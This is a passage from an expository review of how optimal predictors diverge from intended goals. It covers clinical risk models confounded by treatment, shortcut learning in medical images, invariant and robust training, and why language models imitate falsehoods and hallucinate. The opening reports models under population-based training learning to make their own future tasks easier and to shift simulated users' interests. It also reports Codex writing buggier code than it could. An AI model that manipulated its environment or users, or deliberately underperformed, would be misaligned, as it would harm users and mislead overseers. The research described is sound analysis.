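Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the model to reduce its current error, almost never led models to make the high prediction, which would have made their future task easier. The researchers then kept the same loss but added population-based training, a popular method that trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models that had made their own future task easier now had lower errors at selection, so they were copied more often. With large populations, the method often produced models that made the high prediction.

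Models can also learn this behaviour without such a selection step. In a second test, one choice lowered the current reward but raised the next one. A simple reinforcement learner set up to count only the current reward still settled on the long-term strategy in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation. When a learner usually repeats its previous choice, the delayed benefit of that choice tends to arrive as it makes the same choice again.

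To fix this, they moved the models between separate copies of the environment, so that one model's sacrifice benefited another. This brought the behaviour close to normal levels in both tests. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had improved accuracy but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Recommendations changed users' interests by design in that simulation, so it shows only that a training method can amplify such changes, not that real recommenders do so. The section "Why the gap is hard to verify" discusses whether influence on the world should count as part of optimal prediction.

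### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

For triage, the more direct remedy is to predict P(Yₜ = 1 | x), the risk if the patient receives treatment t. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. A doctor could then compare a patient's risk at home with the risk in intensive care, and the patient could weigh the difference against the side effects.

Doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect survival. Suppose 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients have the same recorded characteristics. Intensive care halves the risk of death in both groups, from 40% to 20% for the severely ill and from 10% to 5% for the mildly ill. Doctors send 80 of the severely ill patients and 20 of the mildly ill ones to intensive care.

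| Care | Severe cases (deaths) | Mild cases (deaths) | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 80 (16) | 20 (1) | 17% |
| Ordinary | 20 (8) | 80 (8) | 16% |

A model that has treatment as an input but not severity would conclude that intensive care is slightly harmful. If the records include severity, s, one can estimate the risk separately for severe and mild cases and average the results over all patients:

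P(Yₜ = 1 | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, s, T = t)

This gives the correct figures, 12.5% with intensive care and 25% with ordinary care.

The calculation assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Statisticians call this unconfoundedness, and the data alone can't confirm it. The calculation also needs some patients of each type under each treatment, which the asthma example lacks. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) explain in *From algorithms to action* that randomised trials guarantee unconfoundedness because chance decides who receives the treatment, but that single trials are usually too small to take many patient characteristics into account. Ordinary hospital records cover more patients but may lack important variables. The researchers recommend drawing a diagram of what is thought to cause what, then testing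 how much the results would change if some of these assumptions were wrong.

Heart disease is a common application. QRISK, a model used in British primary care, predicts a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. According to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, recommends that doctors consider statins for anyone whose risk is above 10%. To make that decision, doctors need to know the person's risk without treatment. QRISK's developers excluded people who were on treatment at the start, but the review notes that this doesn't account for those who begin it later. Suppose a group has an untreated risk of 12%, and two-thirds of them soon start a drug that cuts the risk by 30%. The group's recorded risk will be 9.6%, and a model trained on those records would place similar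 patients below the 10% threshold for the drug, even though their risk without it is 12%.

Repeat visits can also lead a doctor to count a drug's effect twice. This happens if the drug lowers a patient's blood pressure and the doctor enters the new reading into the model, then subtracts the drug's expected benefit. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) proposes keeping blood pressure at its untreated level in the calculation. In the records of 4 million people in Britain, this removed the inconsistencies between visits without making the model worse at ranking patients.

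### Guidance for clinical models

Much of the official guidance still concentrates on accuracy. *From algorithms to action* argues that a model could meet every item on the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing prediction models and still harm patients, because the checklist accepts models that ignore treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly criticise the American and European drug regulators, whose plans for monitoring AI models after release focus mostly on predictive performance. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which replaced the 2015 reporting standard for prediction models, has 27 items intended to make study reports complete and transparent. Good reporting makes a model easier to appraise, but the model may still predict the wrong risk for the decision at hand.

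Researchers disagree about how far to take this criticism. In psychiatry, Krishnadas and colleagues concluded that any prediction model without a causal basis may be futile or even harmful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call this overstated and misleading because such models aim to estimate a person's risk, not the effect of an intervention. Their objection is reasonable for uses such as planning staffing or deciding whom to monitor more closely. It also partly holds for treatment decisions when the people at highest risk benefit most and few patients in the records received the treatment. The asthma model did not meet the second condition, because the patients it ranked safest had received the most treatment.

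*From algorithms to action* suggests that where a cluster randomised trial is cheap, developers can build an ordinary prediction model and test whether it helps. Where a trial would be expensive or unethical, they should instead predict outcomes under each treatment, which requires extra assumptions. Models that predict outcomes under each treatment remain uncommon in at least some fields. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review of work on conditions such as multiple sclerosis, finds that most available models still estimate prognosis under the care that patients happened to receive.

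## Medical images: when misleading cues belong to the best predictor

In the pneumonia records, doctors' decisions had changed the outcomes the models learned to predict. In medical images, doctors' decisions can also show up in the input. A dermatologist who suspects a mole is cancerous may mark the skin around it with violet surgical ink before photographing it. If ink is more common in the training images of cancers, a model can learn to treat it as a sign of cancer.

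Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the settings where people will use the model. The best-known medical examples date from 2018 to 2021 and involve networks that are small by today's standards. Larger networks won't necessarily avoid shortcuts, because the predictor with the lowest possible risk may depend on them too.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network that was trained on more than 120,000 images and approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 130 moles with and without ink, then cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

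| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 benign moles) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

The moles were the same each time, so the 41 extra false alarms came from the ink. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was common among the melanomas in the training images. The network also did better on the cropped images than on the images without ink, so something else in the surrounding skin may also have misled it, or cropping may have made the moles easier to see.

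### Why the best predictor uses the ink

Suppose that half of the training images show melanomas. A mole's appearance suggests the correct diagnosis 75% of the time, in training and everywhere else. In training, 90% of melanomas and 10% of benign moles have ink, so ink agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time. In the clinic that will use the model, ink agrees with the diagnosis only 10% of the time. Suppose also that the two cues err independently.

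A cue that is right 75% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 3, and one that is right 90% of the time changes them by a factor of 9. Combining these factors gives the probability of melanoma for each kind of image:

| Appearance of the mole | Ink | Probability in training | Probability in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Yes | 96% | 25% |
| Malignant | No | 25% | 96% |
| Benign | Yes | 75% | 4% |
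| Benign | No | 4% | 75% |

Under log loss, the best predictor for the training data outputs the training probabilities. With a cut-off of 50%, it classifies every mole with ink as a melanoma and every other mole as benign. It is right 90% of the time in training and 10% in the clinic. The intended model, which uses only the mole's appearance, is right 75% of the time in both.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure mode. A predictor that relies on the right features cannot perform best on the training distribution, because other features are strongly associated with the label there but not in some settings that matter. They point out that a doctor who marks a mole with ink may know things that the image does not show, such as the patient's report that it grew quickly. The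 ink carries some of this information, so the optimal predictor has to use it. But the model is meant to help doctors make this judgement, so there may be no ink yet when they use it.

A reversal from 90% to 10% is extreme. If the clinic used no ink at all, the model would classify every mole as benign and miss every melanoma. If ink agreed with the diagnosis 80% of the time in the clinic, the model would be right 80% of the time and still outperform the intended one. In this example, the shortcut reduces accuracy only if the agreement falls below 75%.

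### X-rays that reveal the hospital

A shortcut can also be spread across the whole image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were often too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray, and its labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

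The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH, then measured its AUC on new images:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network ranked patients better across the two hospitals than within either one. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

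The optimal predictor should use this information. Suppose a shadow on the lung is five times as common with pneumonia as without it. At Mount Sinai, where the probability of pneumonia is 34.2%, the shadow raises it to 72%. At NIH, the same shadow raises it to only 6%. Both figures are correct for their hospitals, so a model that gave both patients the same score would have a higher expected loss. At a new hospital where 1% of patients have pneumonia, the shadow would mean a 5% probability, but if that hospital's images resembled Mount Sinai's, the model would predict 72%. Giving missed cases more weight, as in the X-ray experiments that varied these weights, would multiply all the odds by the same factor, so the ratio of the odds between hospitals would stay the same.

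Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital an image came from. It correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One possible cue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which differed between hospitals. Covering the tokens would not have removed every cue. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

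Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

In another experiment, Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis. They selected 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

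| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A larger difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals improved the model's results at those hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the gain at the original hospitals is clear. When the rates are equal, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the diagnosis, so the optimal predictor doesn't need to use it.

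Balancing the data in this way directly addresses a shortcut the designer knows about, but it requires discarding images. It may also be unnecessary if the alternative is a model trained on less varied data. The model trained on the original, unbalanced data from both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than models trained only on data from NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756), though these differences are also uncertain.

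### COVID-19 detectors and the limits of outside testing

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and many developers combined positive images from one collection with negative images from another. In the extreme case, an image's source then determines its label. A predictor that recognises the source has zero risk, and one that relies on the lungs can't match it if even a few infected patients have normal-looking X-rays. In a 2021 news item from the University of Washington's Allen School, Joseph Janizek called this worst-case confounding and explained that it lets a system recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

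*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines the use of shortcuts by models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, then made small changes to it to produce hundreds of variants. The models performed worse on new datasets.

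Testing a model at new hospitals doesn't always expose a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. DeGrave and colleagues warned of this in a 2020 preprint and recommended methods that explain which parts of an image a model uses. Zech and colleagues give an example with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A model that detects tubes could do well on X-rays from any hospital where patients have already been treated, yet miss new patients in an emergency department.

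A fall in performance isn't proof of a shortcut either. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 model's AUC was 0.76 on its original dataset but 0.67 on a second one from the same institution. The second dataset covered a longer period, so the patients or the disease may have changed. To show that a shortcut caused the fall, researchers have to change the suspected cue while keeping the rest of the image the same, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink.

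### Looking for cues that work at every hospital

A designer who doesn't know which cues are misleading may still have data from several hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues mention methods that use such data to find relationships that hold in every environment. A prominent one is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the image, and a readout w, which turns them into a prediction. With Rₑ for the risk in environment e, the objective is

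minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other readout w′ has a lower risk Rₑ(w′ ∘ Φ)

Suppose the training images come from two hospitals, and ink agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time at one and 85% at the other. The best prediction for a mole with ink is then a 95% chance of melanoma at the first hospital and 85% at the second. No single readout of the ink is best at both, so a representation of ink alone fails the condition, as does one that keeps both ink and appearance. A representation of appearance alone passes because appearance has the same relationship to the diagnosis at both hospitals. IRM's optimum is therefore the intended model, which is 75% accurate.

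This depends on the loss and on ink's reliability differing between the hospitals. If ink agreed with the diagnosis 90% of the time at both, it would pass the condition and IRM would return the ordinary optimum. Under zero-one loss, the best readout at both hospitals is to call every mole with ink a melanoma, so ink passes even when its reliability differs.

Two hospitals may also be too few if there is more than one shortcut. Suppose some photographs include a ruler, and its presence agrees with the diagnosis 85% of the time at the hospital where ink is 95% reliable, and 95% of the time at the other. Neither cue passes IRM's test alone, but the number of cues present does. If an image has both ink and a ruler, the probability of melanoma is 99% at both hospitals. If it has one of them, the probability is 50%, and if it has neither, 1%. A model that uses this count, and relies on the mole's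 appearance when only one cue is present, is right about 95% of the time in training, so IRM selects it over the intended model. In a clinic where ink and rulers each agreed with the diagnosis only 10% of the time, the model that counts cues would be right 14.5% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2021 that this problem is general. In their linear setting, IRM reliably recovers the intended predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of misleading features. For nonlinear models, they found that IRM can fail badly when test data differ enough from the training data, which is the situation IRM was designed to handle.

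The condition on the readout is also hard to enforce in a neural network. The practical version of IRM replaces it with a penalty, whose strength λ the designer chooses:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(s · f)/ds at s = 1)² ]

The penalty checks only whether multiplying all the model's scores by a constant would reduce the risk in each environment. This is a much weaker test than comparing the readout with every alternative. Also in 2021, Kamath and colleagues showed that the practical version can prefer predictors that depend on the shortcut, even in very simple problems with unlimited data, and can do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

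### Training for the worst case

Another approach is to choose the model that does best under the least favourable conditions. Distributionally robust training defines a set U of distributions close to the training distribution and minimises the highest expected loss within it:

minimise over f: max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)]

Training for the worst case can have the same optimum as ordinary training. In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, Holland (2024) restates a theorem that Hu and colleagues proved in 2018: under zero-one loss, any classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate is also optimal in the worst case over U. The theorem applies when U contains every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution, for a broad family of distance measures.

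In the ink example, suppose any image can be given up to twice its usual weight. The worst case doubles the weight of the images a model gets wrong, which raises the error rate from 10% to 20% for the model that follows the ink and from 25% to 50% for the intended model. Because every error counts equally, this reweighting can't make a classifier with fewer errors do worse than one with more.

Networks usually train on a smoother loss, such as log loss, for which the theorem doesn't hold. But Holland proves a related result for two-class problems and models flexible enough to represent any function. One criterion it covers is tilted risk, (1/γ) · log E[exp(γ · loss)], which gives more weight to large losses when γ is positive. Every optimum of this criterion also has the lowest possible error rate. The result doesn't cover conditional value-at-risk, which averages only the worst losses. Holland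 also gives an example of a less flexible model for which the result fails.

Holland also trained networks on four collections of ordinary images and tuned each method for accuracy on held-out images. In every trial, the best setting for tilted risk was γ = 0, which is ordinary training. All the methods had about the same test accuracy. These experiments didn't involve shortcuts, but tuning for held-out accuracy would also be a problem in the ink example. On held-out images from the training hospitals, the model that follows the ink is right 90% of the time and the intended one only 75%, so the designer would choose the wrong model.

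Robust training can help if the designer specifies what might change. Holland writes that Hu and colleagues proposed limiting the worst case to changes in a simple underlying variable. For example, a designer could divide the training images into those where ink agrees with the diagnosis and those where it does not, and consider only changes in the sizes of the two groups.

| Rule | Errors where ink agrees | Errors where ink disagrees | Worst group |
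|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the ink | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the mole's appearance | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Of all the rules based on these two cues, only the intended model now achieves the lowest worst-case error. But someone has to know that ink matters and record whether each training image contains it. IRM needs only a record of which hospital each image came from, but it relies on much stronger assumptions about how the hospitals differ.

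### Shortcuts that the optimum doesn't need

These methods are all meant to change an optimum that depends on a shortcut. Networks also learn shortcuts when the optimum does not depend on them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider tasks in which the intended cue fully determines the label, such as recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities. In such tasks a shortcut adds no information, so the Bayes-optimal predictor ignores it.

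A linear model was trained on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 inputs each. One input always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and matched the label 90% of the time. The rest were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, and accuracy fell below 40%. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the others.

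Their explanation is that training favours small weights. Once a linear model classifies every example correctly, making its scores larger lowers the log loss further. Gradient descent then moves towards the rule that reaches a given score on every training example with the smallest weights. The shortcut in this experiment is a large input, so a small weight on it is enough to reach that score.

Suppose a model scores ten images, and a positive score means melanoma. The lesion's appearance is always right, counting as +1 for melanoma and −1 otherwise. Ink is more conspicuous and counts as +10 if present and −10 if absent. It is right for nine images, but the tenth is a melanoma without ink. That image also has a speck of dust, which counts as +10 there and 0 in the other images.

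| Rule | Weight on appearance | Weight on ink | Weight on dust | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Both rules give every melanoma a score of +1 and every benign mole a score of −1. For the tenth image, the ink contributes −1 and the dust +2. The shortcut rule has much smaller weights, so training ends up close to it. On a new image without the dust, the prediction depends on the ink.

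Puli and colleagues prove that something similar happens in their artificial data if the shortcut is large enough and has few enough exceptions that the model can memorise them using noise. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples, which people usually consider safe.

They propose a loss that rewards higher scores only up to a point and penalises them beyond it. This pushes the model to classify all examples with the same margin. In their data, where noise affects every image, memorising the exceptions makes the margins uneven. They prove that with more examples than inputs, a linear model with equal margins must rely on the intended cue alone. They report that losses of this kind reduced shortcut learning in several vision and language tasks without requiring shortcut labels in the training data.

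Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured how much more networks rely on a shortcut than the optimal classifier does, which may itself make some use of it. They constructed data with two cues and found that networks relied too much on the shortcut when it was easier to extract than the intended cue. This happened even when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the intended cue 90%, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. In another test, the cues were the colours of a circle and a square, and an image classifier relied too much on the colour of the larger shape.

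Unlike Puli and colleagues, they found little bias in linear models. This may be because both of their cues are sometimes wrong and their data contain no separate noise that a model could use to memorise the exceptions, so a linear model can't fit every example.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) studied how the training procedure affects reliance on shortcuts. They trained networks to classify coloured digits, with colour as the shortcut. The networks learned colour first and the digits later. Adding random noise to the images increased their reliance on colour, while using fewer examples in each training step reduced it. To explain these results, Li and colleagues developed a theory that assumes a network contains separate parts for the two cues. It also assumes that the intended cue is always right, so, like the theory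 of Puli and colleagues, it concerns shortcuts that the optimum doesn't need.

### Which explanation fits medical images

In medicine, the intended cue rarely determines the label. Zech and colleagues note that doctors diagnose pneumonia from a patient's history and symptoms as well as the X-ray. A suspicious mole may look harmless in a photograph. The optimal predictor can therefore predict better by using whatever else the image reveals. Equal margins don't fix this, because the intended cue is sometimes wrong, so the designer has to change the data or the objective.

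A network may still rely on the shortcut more than the best predictor does, especially if the shortcut is as conspicuous as ink. More images from the same hospitals should reduce this excess, because exceptions become harder to memorise, but they will not reduce the reliance that the best predictor shares.

D'Amour and colleagues add that the optimum is not the whole explanation, because two models trained in the same way should then fail in the same way. They often find large differences between such models, even when their accuracy on the training distribution is the same. The section "Why the gap is hard to verify" discusses this underspecification and the tests that can reveal it.

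## Language models: likely text is not the same as true text

Text carries traces of what its writers believed, much as medical images carry traces of how hospitals work. A language model learns from the false beliefs as well as the true ones.

A chat assistant starts out as a base model, a neural network that predicts text. Its developers collect web pages, books and computer code and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

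p̂(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p̂(w₁) · p̂(w₂ | w₁) · … · p̂(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂ over the collection. Because log loss is strictly proper, the optimum is p̂ = p, where p is the distribution the training text comes from. The best possible model therefore produces each statement, true or false, as often as people write it.

Suppose 60% of texts about smashing a mirror continue with seven years of bad luck, and 40% mention only broken glass. The optimal model assigns these continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%. A model that assigned 95% to the broken glass would be more accurate about mirrors, but its expected loss would be 1.82 instead of 0.673. An application that always picks the likelier continuation would give users the superstition every time.

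### Popular falsehoods

The mirror example comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early test of this problem. The paper calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the distribution of the training text. It contrasts these with arithmetic errors. Asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. Hardly anyone writes that wrong answer, so fitting the training text better should remove the error, but it should make imitative falsehoods more common.

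To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked about the mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

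Part of this trend comes from the scoring, since "No comment" counts as truthful and the smaller models gave less informative answers. The choice of questions could also have contributed. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of them by discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so that model might have failed the remaining ones because of some other weakness, such as trouble with odd phrasing. As a check, they asked questions that had the same syntax but didn't involve misconceptions. Larger models did better on those, which supports the imitation theory.

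These results don't describe current assistants. After pretraining, developers train a model further, including on human ratings, in stages known as post-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that several such methods have reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This fits the view of Lin and colleagues that training objectives other than imitation were more promising than larger models. A high score on *TruthfulQA* today would be hard to interpret, because its questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may be in the training text.

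### Buggy code

The best prediction of how a text continues depends on who seems to be writing it. Suppose a fifth of programmers are careless and put a bug in half of their functions, while the others put one in 5% of theirs. If a file begins with a buggy function, there is a 71% chance that its author is careless, so the next function has a 37% chance of a bug, compared with 10% if the first function is correct. A perfect predictor of code would therefore write more bugs for a user whose own code has bugs, even though this user presumably wants working code too.

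*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports this behaviour in Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Codex wrote buggy code more often after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a good one, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. Its developers called this misalignment because the model's results with good prompts showed that Codex could do better. They thought confusion from unfamiliar input was unlikely to be a major factor, because the training code from GitHub contained plenty of similar bugs.

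Later measurements are harder to interpret. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four small models on completing partly written programs. When the partial code was clean, 41.1–54.9% of completions passed the tests. When it contained a potential bug, only 0.5–3.1% passed, fewer than when the models were given no partial code (3.9–9.3%). The paper suggests that the models overlook the small change and continue with a common pattern, or can't work around the bug because good code rarely contains such workarounds. Competent code would also fail if it followed an undetected bug, so the drop doesn't show that the models were imitating careless programmers. Both studies predate today's coding assistants, which are far more capable and have had much more post-training.

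### Errors from text without errors

Models also make false statements that nobody has written. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true.

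Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. All training text comes from V. Now imagine an exam in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the examinee if one reads its answer as "valid" whenever p̂(x) is above 1/|E|. Let m be the share of items it gets wrong, and err the probability that a text it generates is an error. Then

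err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold with their true total in the training distribution.

The 2 arises for both kinds of mistake the model can make on the exam. Each error that the model accepts as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the valid texts that the model rejects make up a share s of the exam, they make up 2s of the training distribution, since only half the exam comes from there. A calibrated model must then also give a total probability of about 2s to the texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for only a little of this, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| together, so the rest goes to errors.

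For a single unknown birthday, the bound is very close to the actual error rate. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies them all as errors. It is therefore wrong on the valid half of the exam only, which makes m one half. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

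Log loss tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss.

### Facts that appear only once

The number of errors this causes depends on how many facts the training text leaves out, which nobody can count directly. Alan Turing found a way to estimate such quantities. If 1,000 observations include 200 things seen exactly once, about 20% of further observations will be of new things. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

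The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once. They serve as a gauge of how many others it never saw.

The full bound has correction terms. With sr for the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N for the number of examples and K for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, it holds with 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, K is 364. With a 20% share and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of only 7.7% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above sr, so for large N the bound is nearly the best possible.

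Training text that contains "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, because a writer's "I don't know" reflects the writer's knowledge rather than the model's. The proof allows for such text. If writers give a date in 90% of the texts that raise the question, a calibrated model will also give one 90% of the time, including for people it has never read about.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version published in *Nature*, that a perfect predictor with unlimited error-free data would make no false statements. In the decomposition of excess risk, invented birthdays are therefore mostly estimation error, whereas the optimal model itself produces the mirror superstition. More text about a person can correct a wrong birthday, but more text about mirrors only makes the 60% estimate more precise.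 But many facts will never appear often enough to be learned, and log loss then favours guessing over abstaining. When the text gives a date, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9, while a model that is certain the text will be "I don't know" has an infinite loss.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that there are finitely many plausible texts, that the training text contains no errors, and that the mix of questions users ask matches the mix in the training text. The part about arbitrary facts also assumes that each fact is random, independent of the others, and expressible in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in practice, where these assumptions fail.

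*Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, a fact is whatever the source of the training text may contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, even if they are true, and a myth that Wikipedia repeated would count as a fact. The newer version lets the designer decide which texts are errors, but it assumes that no errors occur in the training text, so it can't account for imitative falsehoods either.

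The bound poorly explains one familiar kind of hallucination, invented references to books and articles. Because authors list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, few publications should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues reply that a lower bound doesn't rule out additional errors, and suggest that neural networks may store references less well than a database does. This is reasonable, but it means counting rare facts won't predict the error rate on every subject.

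OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain, contrary to some commentators' conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly. The bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training can move a model away from calibration. In tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

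### Exams that reward guessing

Current models still guess, even if post-training can teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores 0.

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. The table gives the expected score for answering at different confidence levels, assuming the confidence is accurate. Abstaining always scores 0.

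| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In general, with confidence p and penalty L, answering is worth p − L(1 − p). This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of t therefore sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

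L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the preprint mistakenly gives 2) and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to established benchmarks and stating them in each question, so that a model can answer more or less cautiously as required.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has graders score answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, which usually includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some factual errors.

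Two OpenAI models illustrate what this kind of grading rewards. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

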